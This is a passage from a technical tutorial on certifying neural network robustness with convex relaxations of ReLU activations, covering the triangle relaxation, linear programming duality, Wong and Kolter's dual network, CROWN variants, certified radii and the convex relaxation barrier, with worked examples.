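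The box relaxation lets h₁ and h₂ range from 0 to 2ε independently, which gives a square in logit space. The square's worst corner, (1 − 2ε, 2ε), has margin 1 − 4ε. Both neurons would have to output 2ε at once to reach that corner, but the first does so only when x₂ = ε and the second only when x₂ = −ε. The linear program keeps the equations for a₁ and a₂, so any change in x₂ that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. This constraint cuts the worst corner off the square and leaves the pentagon.

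The strip also gives 1 − 3ε, although its enclosure is a much larger octagon, with area 7ε² compared with 4ε² for the square and 3.5ε² for the pentagon. The points in the octagon but outside the pentagon all have a negative h₁ or h₂, and none has a margin below 1 − 3ε. The bound depends only on how far the enclosure reaches towards the decision boundary, so the enclosure's area is a poor guide to it. The strip gives a weaker bound than the triangle when a neuron's output increases the margin, because the bound then depends on the lowest output allowed. For a neuron with bounds −1 and 1, that output is 0 on the triangle and −0.5 on the strip.

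The pentagon is larger than the exact set even though the triangle is the tightest enclosure of each ReLU. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) stress in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that "optimal" refers to the single ReLU, not the network. Taking the hull of each neuron's graph separately allows both neurons to be at their upper lines at the same time, which no input can cause in the real network.

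### Why a positive minimum is a proof

The argument that turns a positive minimum into a certificate has four steps:

1. The pre-activation bounds hold. For every input in the ball, every hidden neuron's input lies between its l and its u.
2. The outer polytope contains the adversarial polytope. Take any input x′ in the ball, run the real network on it, and give each variable of the linear program the value it has in that run. The input limits hold because x′ is in the ball, and the affine equations hold because the network computes them. The equations for stable neurons hold because of step 1. For an unstable neuron, the real pair (a, max(0, a)) lies on the bent line and therefore in the triangle. All constraints hold, so the logits f(x′) belong to Z̃_ε(x).
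3. Every margin is positive on the outer polytope. The linear programs establish this, one rival class at a time.
4. Every margin is therefore positive at f(x′). Since x′ was any input in the ball, no flip exists.

The argument doesn't depend on how an attacker searches, so it also covers attacks nobody has invented yet. It holds for any enclosure that satisfies step 2, including the box and the strip.

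If step 1 fails, the rest of the argument can fail too. Shmuel and Katz (2026) note in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* that the linear limits on a neuron are sound only while its input stays within the bounds. In the running example with ε = 0.6, the correct bounds are −1.2 and 1.2. If a faulty program supplied −0.3 and 0.3 instead, the three inequalities would exclude every input above 0.3 to either neuron. The smallest margin would then come out as 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the verifier would certify a ball that contains a flip.

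### What "undecided" means

The argument does not run backwards. A minimum of zero or less shows that some point of the outer polytope is on or past the decision boundary, but that point may be one of the extra ones. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* calls this a one-sided check. The running example shows both possibilities:

| ε | Exact margin, 1 − 2ε | Triangle, 1 − 3ε | Box, 1 − 4ε | Verdict |
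|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Both enclosures certify class A |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | The triangle certifies A; the box is undecided |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 | Both are undecided, although no flip exists |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.4 | Both are undecided, and a flip exists |

The true limit is ε = 0.5, but the triangle relaxation certifies the prediction only for ε below 1/3, and the box only for ε below 1/4. Of the three −0.2 entries in the table, only the one in the exact column means that the decision can flip.

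At ε = 0.4, the linear program reaches its minimum at the input (0.4, 0), among others. Both neurons receive 0.4 there, and the triangle allows each to output up to 0.4/2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If both output 0.6, the logits are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so B appears to win. The real ReLU outputs 0.4 for both neurons, which gives logits of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so A wins by 0.2. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls the area between the linear limits and the true ReLU the relaxation error, and here this error alone makes the bound negative.

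The solution of a linear program always includes an input from the ball, and running the real network on that input is an extra test that takes little compute. At ε = 0.6, the program reaches its minimum at (0.6, 0), among other inputs, and the network predicts B there. This input is an adversarial example, which settles the case. At ε = 0.4, the same test finds no flip at (0.4, 0), but it does not rule out a flip at other inputs, so the case stays undecided.

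### Finding the pre-activation bounds

The linear program takes l and u as given, and its result depends heavily on them. The triangle's upper line is highest above the ReLU at a = 0, where the gap is u|l|/(u−l). If both bounds double, so does the gap. In the running example, bounds of −4ε and 4ε would still be correct but loose. The upper line would become a/2 + 2ε, and the smallest margin would fall from 1 − 3ε to 1 − 5ε, which is worse than the box relaxation gives with the tight bounds.

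The bounds for the first hidden layer can be computed exactly. A neuron with weights w₁, …, wₙ and constant b receives w·x + b at the unperturbed input x. The attacker can raise or lower this value by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), by moving each coordinate by ε in the direction that raises or lowers it. For each neuron in the running example, this maximum change is ε(1 + 1) = 2ε.

Later layers have no such formula, because their inputs have already passed through ReLUs. To bound a neuron in the second hidden layer, a verifier can minimise and then maximise the neuron's input over a linear program that contains only the earlier layers. That program includes triangles for the first layer, and building them requires the first layer's bounds. The third layer needs the second layer's bounds in the same way, so the verifier has to compute bounds layer by layer, from the input towards the output.

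Looseness in one layer's relaxation carries over to later layers. Suppose the running example had another hidden layer with a neuron that receives 1 − h₁ − h₂. At ε = 0.3, this input actually ranges from 0.4 to 1. The triangle relaxation gives 0.1 to 1, which proves that the neuron is always on, so the neuron adds no further error. The box gives −0.2 to 1, so the neuron counts as unstable and the verifier has to enclose a ReLU that never switches.

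Ehlers first uses interval arithmetic to compute rough bounds for the whole network. He then minimises and maximises each neuron's value with the full linear program, uses the tighter bounds to build a tighter program, and can repeat the process. He also adds the condition he is trying to refute, which for a classifier would be that the rival class wins. The resulting bounds hold only for inputs that cause a flip, but they are enough to prove that no such input exists if the constraints contradict each other.

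Solving two linear programs for every neuron takes a lot of computation. A network with 5,000 hidden neurons could need nearly 10,000 of them for a single image before the verifier starts on the margins. Salman and colleagues point out that practical networks can have millions of neurons. Even with two-line relaxations and no solver, computing the bounds recursively takes time that grows with the square of the number of layers, according to *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*.

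One compromise is CROWN-IBP, which computes l and u with the faster box relaxation and uses the tighter two-line relaxation only for the final bound. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reports that CROWN-IBP's precision in practice falls between those of the box relaxation and the two-line relaxation used throughout, although this is not guaranteed for any particular network.

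## Computing the bound with one backward pass

Wong and Kolter compute a lower bound on the linear program's minimum instead of solving the program. The calculation closely resembles backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training.

### Lower bounds from adding up constraints

A search that stops before it reaches the program's minimum gives a number that is too high, which proves nothing.

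Linear programming duality gives lower bounds on the margin. We choose a multiplier for each constraint, which must be zero or positive for an inequality and can have either sign for an equation. Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results produces an inequality that every point of the polytope satisfies. If the multipliers cancel everything except the margin on one side and a constant on the other, the constant is a lower bound on the margin.

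The hand calculation for the running example used this method, with a multiplier of 1 on each of h₁ ≤ a₁/2 + ε, h₂ ≤ a₂/2 + ε and x₁ ≤ ε, and 0 on every other inequality. Adding the multiplied inequalities gave a lower bound of 1 − 3ε on the margin, 1 − h₁ − h₂.

A set of multipliers that cancels in this way is a feasible dual solution, and the dual problem is to find the one with the largest constant. Any feasible dual solution gives a valid lower bound (weak duality), and the best one gives exactly the minimum of the original program (strong duality). A verifier can therefore use any rule to choose feasible multipliers, and a poor choice loosens the bound without making it invalid. Salman and colleagues proved that strong duality also holds, under mild conditions, when the limits on an activation are curved instead of straight.

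### The dual network

Wong and Kolter's Theorem 1 gives a way to choose the multipliers in one pass through the network, from the logits back to the input. The pass starts with the margin c·ẑₖ and rewrites it in terms of successively earlier layers until only the input remains. A list of coefficients, ν, records each neuron's effect on the margin with the sign reversed, so a positive entry means that a larger neuron value lowers the margin.

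1. **Logits.** Set νₖ = −c, so that the margin is −νₖ·ẑₖ.
2. **Affine layers.** Substitute ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ. Then −νᵢ₊₁·ẑᵢ₊₁ = −ν̂ᵢ·zᵢ − νᵢ₊₁·bᵢ, where ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢᵀνᵢ₊₁ and Wᵢᵀ is the matrix Wᵢ with rows and columns swapped. This step is exact.
3. **Stable neurons.** If the neuron is always on, ν = ν̂. If it is always off, ν = 0. This is also exact.
4. **Unstable neurons with ν̂ > 0.** A higher output z lowers the margin, so the worst case lies on the triangle's upper line. Putting z ≤ u(ẑ−l)/(u−l) into the term −ν̂z gives −ν̂z ≥ −νẑ + lν, with ν = ν̂u/(u−l).
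5. **Unstable neurons with ν̂ < 0.** A higher output now raises the margin, so the bound needs a lower limit on z. The line z ≥ αẑ is valid for any α from 0 to 1. This gives −ν̂z ≥ −νẑ, with ν = αν̂.
6. **Input.** After steps 2 to 5 have run through every layer, the remaining term is −ν̂₁·z₁. Each coordinate of z₁ is within ε of x, so this term is at least −ν̂₁·x − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁, where ‖ν̂₁‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

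Collecting the leftovers from all the steps gives the bound:

J = −Σ νᵢ₊₁·bᵢ − ν̂₁·x − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σ lᵢⱼ max(νᵢⱼ, 0)

The first sum runs over the affine layers and the last over the unstable neurons. The four terms have separate meanings:

- −Σ νᵢ₊₁·bᵢ is what the network's constants contribute to the margin.
- −ν̂₁·x is what the unperturbed input contributes.
- −ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ is the most an attacker can gain by moving every coordinate by ε in the harmful direction.
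- The last sum is the price of the relaxation. Each l is negative, so every unstable neuron that can hurt the margin lowers the bound.

By Theorem 1, maximising J over all the α's is the dual of the linear program. Every choice of α gives a valid bound, and the best choice gives the program's minimum.

Wong and Kolter call the rules for ν a dual network because they have the form of a network run backwards. Ordinary backpropagation also multiplies by Wᵢᵀ at each affine layer, and at each ReLU it multiplies by 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The dual network does the same at stable neurons and uses a slope between 0 and 1 at unstable ones. If the ball is so small that every neuron is stable, ν̂₁ is the negative gradient of the margin. The last sum is then empty, and J is the exact minimum.

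### The pass by hand

In the running example, the first layer has the weights W₁ = (1, 1; 1, −1), with a semicolon between rows, and no constants. The second has W₂ = (0, −1; 1, 0) and b₂ = (1, 0), which produce f_A = 1 − h₂ and f_B = h₁. The margin of A over B has c = (1, −1), and both hidden neurons have bounds −2ε and 2ε. The pass is then:

ν₃ = −c = (−1, 1)

ν̂₂ = W₂ᵀν₃ = (1, 1)

ν₂ = (½, ½), since both entries are positive and u/(u−l) = ½

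ν̂₁ = W₁ᵀν₂ = (1, 0)

The constants contribute −ν₃·b₂ = 1. The unperturbed input is zero, so it contributes nothing. The attacker's term is −ε(1 + 0) = −ε, and each unstable neuron costs 2ε × ½ = ε. In total,

J = 1 − ε − 2ε = 1 − 3ε.

This equals the linear program's minimum, and it took two small matrix products. The second entry of ν̂₁ is zero because the effects of x₂ on the two neurons cancel out.

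### Choosing the slope α

No α appeared in that calculation, because both hidden neurons can only lower the margin. Suppose instead that the network has another layer with a neuron that receives h₁ + h₂, and the verifier needs a lower bound on this sum. Now ν̂₂ = (−1, −1). If both hidden neurons use the same α, then ν₂ = (−α, −α) and ν̂₁ = (−2α, 0). The relaxation term is zero for every neuron, and the bound is −2αε.

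Wong and Kolter fix α at u/(u−l) rather than optimising it. Here that value is ½, which gives a lower bound of −ε, so the new neuron counts as unstable. Setting α to 0 gives the true minimum, 0, and the neuron then counts as stable.

The best slope depends on the quantity being bounded as well as on the neuron, so zero is not always the right choice. If the new neuron receives h₁ + h₂ − 2x₁, with x₁ passed along by a neuron that is always on, the same calculation gives a lower bound of −2(1−α)ε. The true minimum is again 0, but the bound reaches it only at α = 1.

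Salman and colleagues recovered several well-known verifiers from one backward recursion, showing that they differ mainly in how they choose α. Weng and colleagues' Fast-Lin makes the same fixed choice as Wong and Kolter. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. DeepPoly (2019) also lets the two slopes differ. α-CROWN, from *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), adjusts every α by gradient steps to improve the bound, moving any value that falls outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest endpoint.

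| Slope in the example | Method | Bound on h₁ + h₂ | Bound on h₁ + h₂ − 2x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | Wong and Kolter, Fast-Lin | −ε | −ε |
| 1 | CROWN | −2ε | 0 |
| Optimised for each quantity | α-CROWN | 0 | 0 |

CROWN does worst on h₁ + h₂. Here u equals |l|, so every α gives the same area, and CROWN's rule sets α to 1 by convention. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, this rule did better than the fixed slope on larger networks, but area is only a proxy for the bound.

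Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than a linear programming solver, although the best α's only match the linear program's minimum when both methods use the same pre-activation bounds. α-CROWN computes the pre-activation bounds with backward passes too, so they depend on the α's of earlier layers, and the gradient steps tighten them along with the final bound. An ordinary solver has to keep l and u fixed, because the program stops being linear once they become variables. In the example, a linear program built with the lower bound −ε has to relax a ReLU that never switches, while α-CROWN can avoid that relaxation by moving α to 0.

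In one test by Xu and colleagues, the optimised bound started well below the linear program's and soon rose above it. A new linear program with the improved pre-activation bounds was only slightly tighter than the optimised bound. Gradient steps may not reach the best α's, but the bound is valid at every step. Xu and colleagues say the method is 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program.

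### Bounds for the hidden neurons

J depends on l and u for every hidden neuron, and Wong and Kolter get these from the same pass. They treat a hidden neuron's input as the output of a smaller network that ends there:

1. Compute the bounds of the first hidden layer exactly, from the sum of the absolute weights.
2. For each neuron in the second hidden layer, run the pass once on its input to get l. Run it again on minus its input and reverse the sign of the result to get u.
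3. Use the new bounds to sort the second layer's neurons into on, off and unstable, then go on to the third layer, and so on to the logits.

For a second-layer neuron that receives 1 − h₁ − h₂, the first run is the calculation above and gives the lower bound l = 1 − 3ε. The second run gives the upper bound u = 1 + ε with the fixed slope, or u = 1 with α = 0.

The fixed slope gives a looser bound here, but it saves computation by making the whole backward pass linear. The verifier can then use one set of matrix products to compute both l and u, and can extend these products one layer at a time instead of starting again from each new layer.

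The single backward pass is the last step, after the bounds on the hidden neurons are known, and finding those bounds takes most of the computation. Wong and Kolter's algorithm has to send one vector through the network for every input coordinate, and another from the middle of the network for every unstable neuron. This is manageable for a handwritten digit, which has 784 coordinates, but they called it completely infeasible for the large photographs of ImageNet, a standard image collection.

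Zhang and colleagues state that, for a network with m layers of n neurons and n outputs, the total computation CROWN requires is proportional to m²n³, so doubling the width of every layer multiplies it by eight. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) describes a relaxed version of CROWN whose time and memory grow only linearly with the size of the network.

Saving work on the hidden bounds can make the final bound too loose to be useful in deep networks. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) divided verification between two graphics processors (GPUs). One of their methods used the box relaxation for some hidden neurons to avoid sending data between the GPUs. On digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer, its final bounds differed from those of ordinary CROWN by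 less than one ten-millionth for the network labelled 256×2, but by 5.6 for 256×4 and 792 for 256×6. The looser bounds were all still valid, but an error in the hundreds would far exceed any ordinary margin.

### Other perturbation balls

The shape of the ball directly affects only the attacker's term in J. For a ball in the ℓp norm, ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ becomes ε‖ν̂₁‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For a Euclidean ball, p and q are both 2, so the term is ε times the ordinary length of ν̂₁. For the ℓ1 ball, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, the term is ε times the largest absolute entry of ν̂₁. The pass can handle round balls because it only has to minimize one linear function over the ball, and there is a formula for that minimum.

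The pre-activation bounds also change. In the running example with a Euclidean ball, each neuron's input lies between −√2ε and √2ε. The pass gives J = 1 − (1 + √2)ε, or about 1 − 2.41ε, compared with a true minimum of 1 − 2ε.

The Euclidean case is much harder in high dimensions. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to bounding each neuron with a separate interval. Together, these intervals form a box. A box around a ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, and the linear limits have to hold out to those corners. For one adversarially trained digit classifier and a Euclidean radius of 0.25, α-CROWN certified none of the test images, although PGD failed to flip 98.5% of them. Chiu and colleagues' method, which tracks the tilted ellipsoid that a layer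 makes from a ball, certified 90.5%.

### Other activations and attention layers

The lines above and below the ReLU are the only part of the pass that is specific to it. Zhang and colleagues extended the method to any activation that a verifier can enclose between two straight lines on the interval from l to u. Their main examples are the sigmoid, tanh and arctan, which are S-shaped curves that bend upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right.

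If the interval lies to the right of zero, the straight line between the curve's two end points runs below the curve, and any tangent runs above it. To the left of zero, the line between the end points runs above the curve and any tangent runs below it. If the interval spans zero, the upper line starts at the left end point and touches the curve to the right of zero, and the lower line starts at the right end point and touches the curve to the left of zero. A binary search finds the touching points. If a touching point would lie beyond the interval, the line through both end points replaces the tangent. Zhang and colleagues measured about 20% more computation time than for ReLU networks.

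Attention layers, the central component of transformers, multiply computed values by each other and apply a softmax, which involves exponentials and a division. Products have simple linear limits too. If v ≥ l_v and w ≥ l_w, then (v − l_v)(w − l_w) can't be negative, and multiplying out gives

vw ≥ l_w v + l_v w − l_v l_w.

The right-hand side is linear in v and w, so the backward pass can continue through it. An upper bound follows in the same way from v ≥ l_v and w ≤ u_w. The α,β-CROWN verifier applies this approach to general computation graphs, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) lists multiplication, division and trigonometric functions among the operations the verifier supports. An attention layer chains several such operations, and each adds relaxation error.

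### How large a network can be

In 2018, Weng and colleagues could bound networks with more than 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds on one processor core. Chiu and colleagues now say that bound propagation, the common name for this family of methods, scales to millions of neurons. Memory has become a major limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, which has over a billion weights. A batch of 2,048 examples used about 27 GB of memory on one GPU, and dividing the matrices between two GPUs halved that. The experiment measured memory, not whether the bounds were tight enough to certify anything.

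α-CROWN produced a proof, without any further search, for a large residual network that sorts small colour images into 100 classes. The network's roughly 24 million weights take up about 95 MB, but the α's took more than 4 GB because α-CROWN stores separate slopes for separate quantities. In a six-layer digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights, the α's took 1.5 GB when the verifier worked on thousands of subproblems at once. The transformer in the same study was much smaller, with two blocks and about 75,000 parameters.

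### The certified radius

The certified radius of an input is the largest ε at which J is still positive for every rival class. No perturbation within this radius can flip the classification, so the decision boundary is at least that far away. In the running example, the certified radius is 1/3 and the boundary is at distance 1/2.

The radius usually has no formula, because l, u and the slopes all change with ε. A verifier has to try a value, recompute every bound and adjust. Zhang and colleagues use a binary search. Wong and Kolter use Newton's method, which follows the slope of J to the point where J is zero, and they needed five or six steps per image. If an attack such as PGD finds a flip at some ε, that ε is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

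In 2018, Wong and Kolter computed the radius for MNIST images with pixel values from 0 to 1. The radius was around 0.007 for images that a network with standard training classified correctly, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit pixel. It was about 0.1 for a network they had trained to keep J high at ε = 0.1. The standard network's radius was small partly because the bounds were loose, but the network was also fragile. PGD at ε = 0.1 raised its error from about 1% to 82%.

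The radii of other ordinary networks were similar or smaller. On a four-layer MNIST network, Zhang and colleagues raised the average radius from 0.0082 with Fast-Lin to 0.0100 with CROWN, testing only one randomly chosen rival class per image. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average radius rose by 26%, from 0.0013 to 0.0017. On a 0-to-1 pixel scale, 0.0017 is still less than half the smallest possible change to a pixel value in an 8-bit image.

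## How loose the outer polytope is and why

In Wong and Kolter's random network at ε = 0.05, layer-by-layer intervals make the first logit's range about 630 times too wide, while the outer polytope built from triangles follows the true set closely. The fit is this good only because the ball is small. When Wong and Kolter raised ε to 0.1 and then to 0.25, the fit became much worse because more neurons were unstable and each unstable neuron had a larger triangle.

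### Where the extra points come from

Each triangle constrains a neuron's output only in terms of that neuron's own input. In the running example, with h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), the linear program gives a margin of 1 − 3ε instead of 1 − 2ε only because it loses the dependence between the two neurons.

In deeper networks, errors also build up from layer to layer, at a rate that depends on the weights. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, analysed a network in which every layer has d neurons, every weight is 1/dᵖ and there are no bias terms. Only the first hidden layer adds error, because all later neurons receive positive inputs and are always on. Each later layer then multiplies that error by d¹⁻ᵖ. With 100 neurons per layer, the error shrinks tenfold per layer if p = 1.5 and grows tenfold if p = 0.5. However,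 the network's outputs shrink or grow by the same factor, so the relative error stays the same. This example doesn't include the more damaging kind of build-up, in which loose bounds create new unstable neurons.

The fast backward pass adds a further loss if it uses poor slopes, as happened with Wong and Kolter's fixed slope for h₁ + h₂ in the running example. Tang proved that, in some networks, this loss can make a pass that runs all the way back to the input give an arbitrarily worse bound than one that stops at a later layer and uses that layer's intervals. Better slopes can remove this loss, but they can't improve the bound beyond the linear program's minimum.

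### Solving the best linear program exactly

In 2019 it was unclear whether certificates were weak because verifiers used shortcuts or because the triangles were too loose. Salman and colleagues settled this by removing the shortcuts. They solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron to get the tightest bounds the triangles allow, then solved the final program exactly for each rival class. The work took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

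They compared the results with three other numbers. PGD gave a lower bound on the true error under attack, and Wong and Kolter's backward pass gave the fast certified bound. Tjeng and colleagues' exact mixed-integer solver gave the true error, or a range where it reached its one-hour time limit. The table gives the share of MNIST test images that each method counts as errors.

| Training and network | ε | PGD | Exact solver | Best linear program | Fast bound |
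|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, two hidden layers | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On PGD examples, two hidden layers | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On PGD examples, one hidden layer | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 60.14% | 67.50% |
| On the dual bound, two hidden layers | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the PGD-trained network with two hidden layers, that computation lowered the certified error by about 10 percentage points, from 71.34% to 61.59%. The true error is at most 34.37%, so at least 27 points of the remaining certified error come from the relaxation.

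The causes of the looseness can be separated in the network with one hidden layer, because both methods compute exact bounds on its hidden neurons and no error builds up across layers. The 7 points between the fast bound and the best program therefore come entirely from the choice of slopes. Relaxing each neuron separately, which ignores the dependence between neurons, adds at least another 29 points (from 60.14% down to at most 30.81%), at least four times as much as the slopes.

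Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii, using only ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 because of the computation required. On MNIST, the smallest ε at which PGD found a flip was 1.5 to 5 times the radius certified by the best program, for networks with ordinary or PGD training. For networks trained on the dual bound, the ratio was below 1.5. On CIFAR-10, it was between 1.5 and 2 for all models.

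"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" concluded that there is a limit to how tight a verifier's bounds can be if it encloses each activation separately. This limit applies to the box relaxation, Fast-Lin, CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method. It also applies to the later α-CROWN, which can't give tighter bounds than a linear program in which every hidden bound is already the tightest the triangle relaxation allows. The limit does not apply to exact solvers, semidefinite relaxations, or methods that relax several neurons together or a neuron together with its weighted sum.

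The barrier mainly affects the certification of networks that were not trained to be certified. For the network trained on the dual bound, in the last row of the table, the best program overstates the true error by less than 3 points. Wong and Kolter had seen the same effect and traced it to the small number of unstable neurons in such networks. In the third hidden layer of their MNIST classifier, about 90% of the neurons were always off. They also trained a network with one hidden layer to recognise human activities from sensor data. At ε = 0.05, a single-step attack raised its error to 22.20%, and the certified error was 22.80%, so the bound overstated the true error by at most 0.6 points. Salman and colleagues accept that the barrier need not hold back certified training, where even the very loose box relaxation does well.

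### A function that no triangle bounds exactly

Since training can make a network easier to bound, it's natural to ask whether every function has some network that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, proved that even the larger of two numbers does not. The obvious network computes it as

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

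A ReLU network can compute the maximum of two inputs as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the maximum is at most 1, but the triangle relaxation gives a looser bound. The hidden neuron receives a number between −1 and 1, so its triangle allows outputs up to (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding x₂ gives (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1. Baader and colleagues showed that for every finite ReLU network that computes the maximum, the relaxation gives an inexact bound on at least one box of inputs. This happens even though the maximum never decreases when an input increases, so evaluating it at two corners of a box gives its exact range.

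Functions of a single input are easier to bound tightly. For example, |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). For x between −1 and 1, the box relaxation gives an upper bound of 2, but the triangles' upper lines, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, add up to 1. Baader and colleagues proved that every convex piecewise linear function of one input has a network that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly. Earlier work had shown that no network makes the box relaxation exact for |x|.

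The impossibility result for the maximum applies only to exact bounds, so it doesn't mean a verifier's bounds must be far off. Baader and colleagues also cite a 2020 theorem that any continuous function on a bounded region has a ReLU network for which even the box relaxation is correct to within any chosen error. The theorem doesn't show whether training would find such a network.

### Keeping track of a neuron's separate inputs

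The triangle is too loose for the maximum because it only uses the difference x₁ − x₂ and ignores the separate values of x₁ and x₂. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, therefore relax the weighted sum and the ReLU together. They consider a neuron y = max(0, w·x + b) whose inputs each range over a known interval, and they derive the convex hull of all pairs (x, y). The lower limits y ≥ 0 and y ≥ w·x + b stay the same. A family of limits replaces the triangle's single upper line:

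y ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ) + ℓ(I)(x_h − L_h)/(U_h − L_h), with the sum over the inputs i in a set I

Here Lᵢ is the end of input i's interval that makes the weighted sum smallest, and Uᵢ is the other end. The number ℓ(I) is the value of w·x + b when the inputs in I are at L and all others are at U. There is one limit for each pair of a set I and an input h outside I where ℓ(I) is at least zero but moving h to L_h would make it negative.

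For h₁ in the running example, both inputs range from −ε to ε and both weights are 1. Taking I = {1} and h = 2 gives ℓ(I) = −ε + ε = 0, so the limit is h₁ ≤ x₁ + ε. Swapping the inputs gives h₁ ≤ x₂ + ε. The triangle's upper line, (x₁ + x₂)/2 + ε, is only the average of these two limits, so the smaller of them is at least as tight everywhere. In the same way, h₂ ≤ x₁ + ε and h₂ ≤ ε − x₂. Adding two of the four gives

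h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₂ + ε) + (ε − x₂) = 2ε,

and the margin is at least 1 − 2ε, the exact answer. For max(x₁, x₂), one of the new limits on the hidden neuron is 1 − x₂, which gives the correct upper bound of 1.

The drawback is that a neuron with 20 inputs can have more than 1.8 million limits, and the maximum grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A verifier can add only the limits it needs, without listing them all. To find the limit that a candidate solution violates most, it sorts the inputs by how far each has moved from L towards U, then adds them to I in that order until the next one would make ℓ negative. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues reduce the time for this search so that it grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

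They also prove that the difference between the triangle's upper limit and theirs can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. In their experiments, a fast backward pass with the new limits certified more cases than the best linear program built from triangles, the method on which Salman and colleagues had spent 22 CPU-years. The hull is optimal only if the neuron's inputs vary independently. Pixels in an ℓ∞ ball do, but the outputs of a hidden layer usually don't, so the relaxation again ignores the dependence between inputs from the second hidden layer onwards.

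### Joint limits on several neurons

A multi-neuron relaxation constrains the outputs of several neurons jointly. One such constraint is h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2ε, which a verifier can also derive directly. If both neurons are on, their outputs add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2ε. If only one is on, its output is at most 2ε and the other's is zero. Adding this constraint to the linear program restores the exact margin of 1 − 2ε.

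The derivation relies on the joint range of the two neurons' inputs. If a verifier used only the separate bounds of −2ε and 2ε on each input, it would have to allow both inputs to reach 2ε at once. Any valid joint limit on the outputs would then have to allow both neurons to output 2ε.

A group of k unstable neurons can have up to 2ᵏ on/off patterns, so finding all the joint limits for a large group takes a lot of computation. There are also many possible groups to choose from: a layer with 1,000 unstable neurons has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Choosing the wrong groups may not help at all. Mao and colleagues give the example of k-ReLU, the first multi-neuron method, which groups only unstable neurons. The network for max(x₁, x₂) has just one, so k-ReLU falls back on the triangle and returns 1.5, because it misses the link between the unstable neuron and the stable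 one that passes on x₂.

Shmuel and Katz compute joint limits for only a few neurons and use tunable single-neuron limits for the rest. To choose those few, they use the rules by which exact verifiers decide which neuron to split into its on and off cases, since those rules are meant to find the neurons whose relaxation adds the most error. In the Marabou verifier, this solved 49% more robustness queries than the basic version, with 17% less running time. The tests used fully connected MNIST networks and compared only methods within Marabou, not the fastest GPU-based verifiers.

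### Why joint limits are not enough either

It might seem that a verifier could always get exact bounds by grouping enough neurons. Mao and colleagues proved that it can't, even if it considers all the neurons of a layer together and computes their convex hull perfectly. Their example uses the set U from earlier, the triangle with two spikes, as the output of a first hidden layer. The next layer has four ReLUs, which compute

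|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| = max(0, u₁ − 1) + max(0, 1 − u₁) + max(0, u₂ − 1) + max(0, 1 − u₂).

In the triangular part of U, u₁ + u₂ is at most 1, so the result is 2 − u₁ − u₂, which is at least 1. On the horizontal spike, u₂ is 0 and u₁ is at least 1, so the result is (u₁ − 1) + 1 = u₁, which is also at least 1. By symmetry, the same bound holds on the vertical spike. The true minimum is therefore 1.

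Any convex set that contains U also contains (1, 1), the midpoint between the tips of the spikes, where the result is 0. The later layers can't exclude this point because their constraints only describe which outputs go with which inputs, and the real second layer has a valid output for the input (1, 1). The verifier therefore returns 0 or less, however many neurons it groups within each layer. Multiplying the output weights by a constant multiplies the error by the same constant, so the error can be arbitrarily large. This scaling alone would prove little because the correct answer grows too, but Mao and colleagues show that the relative error can also be arbitrarily large.

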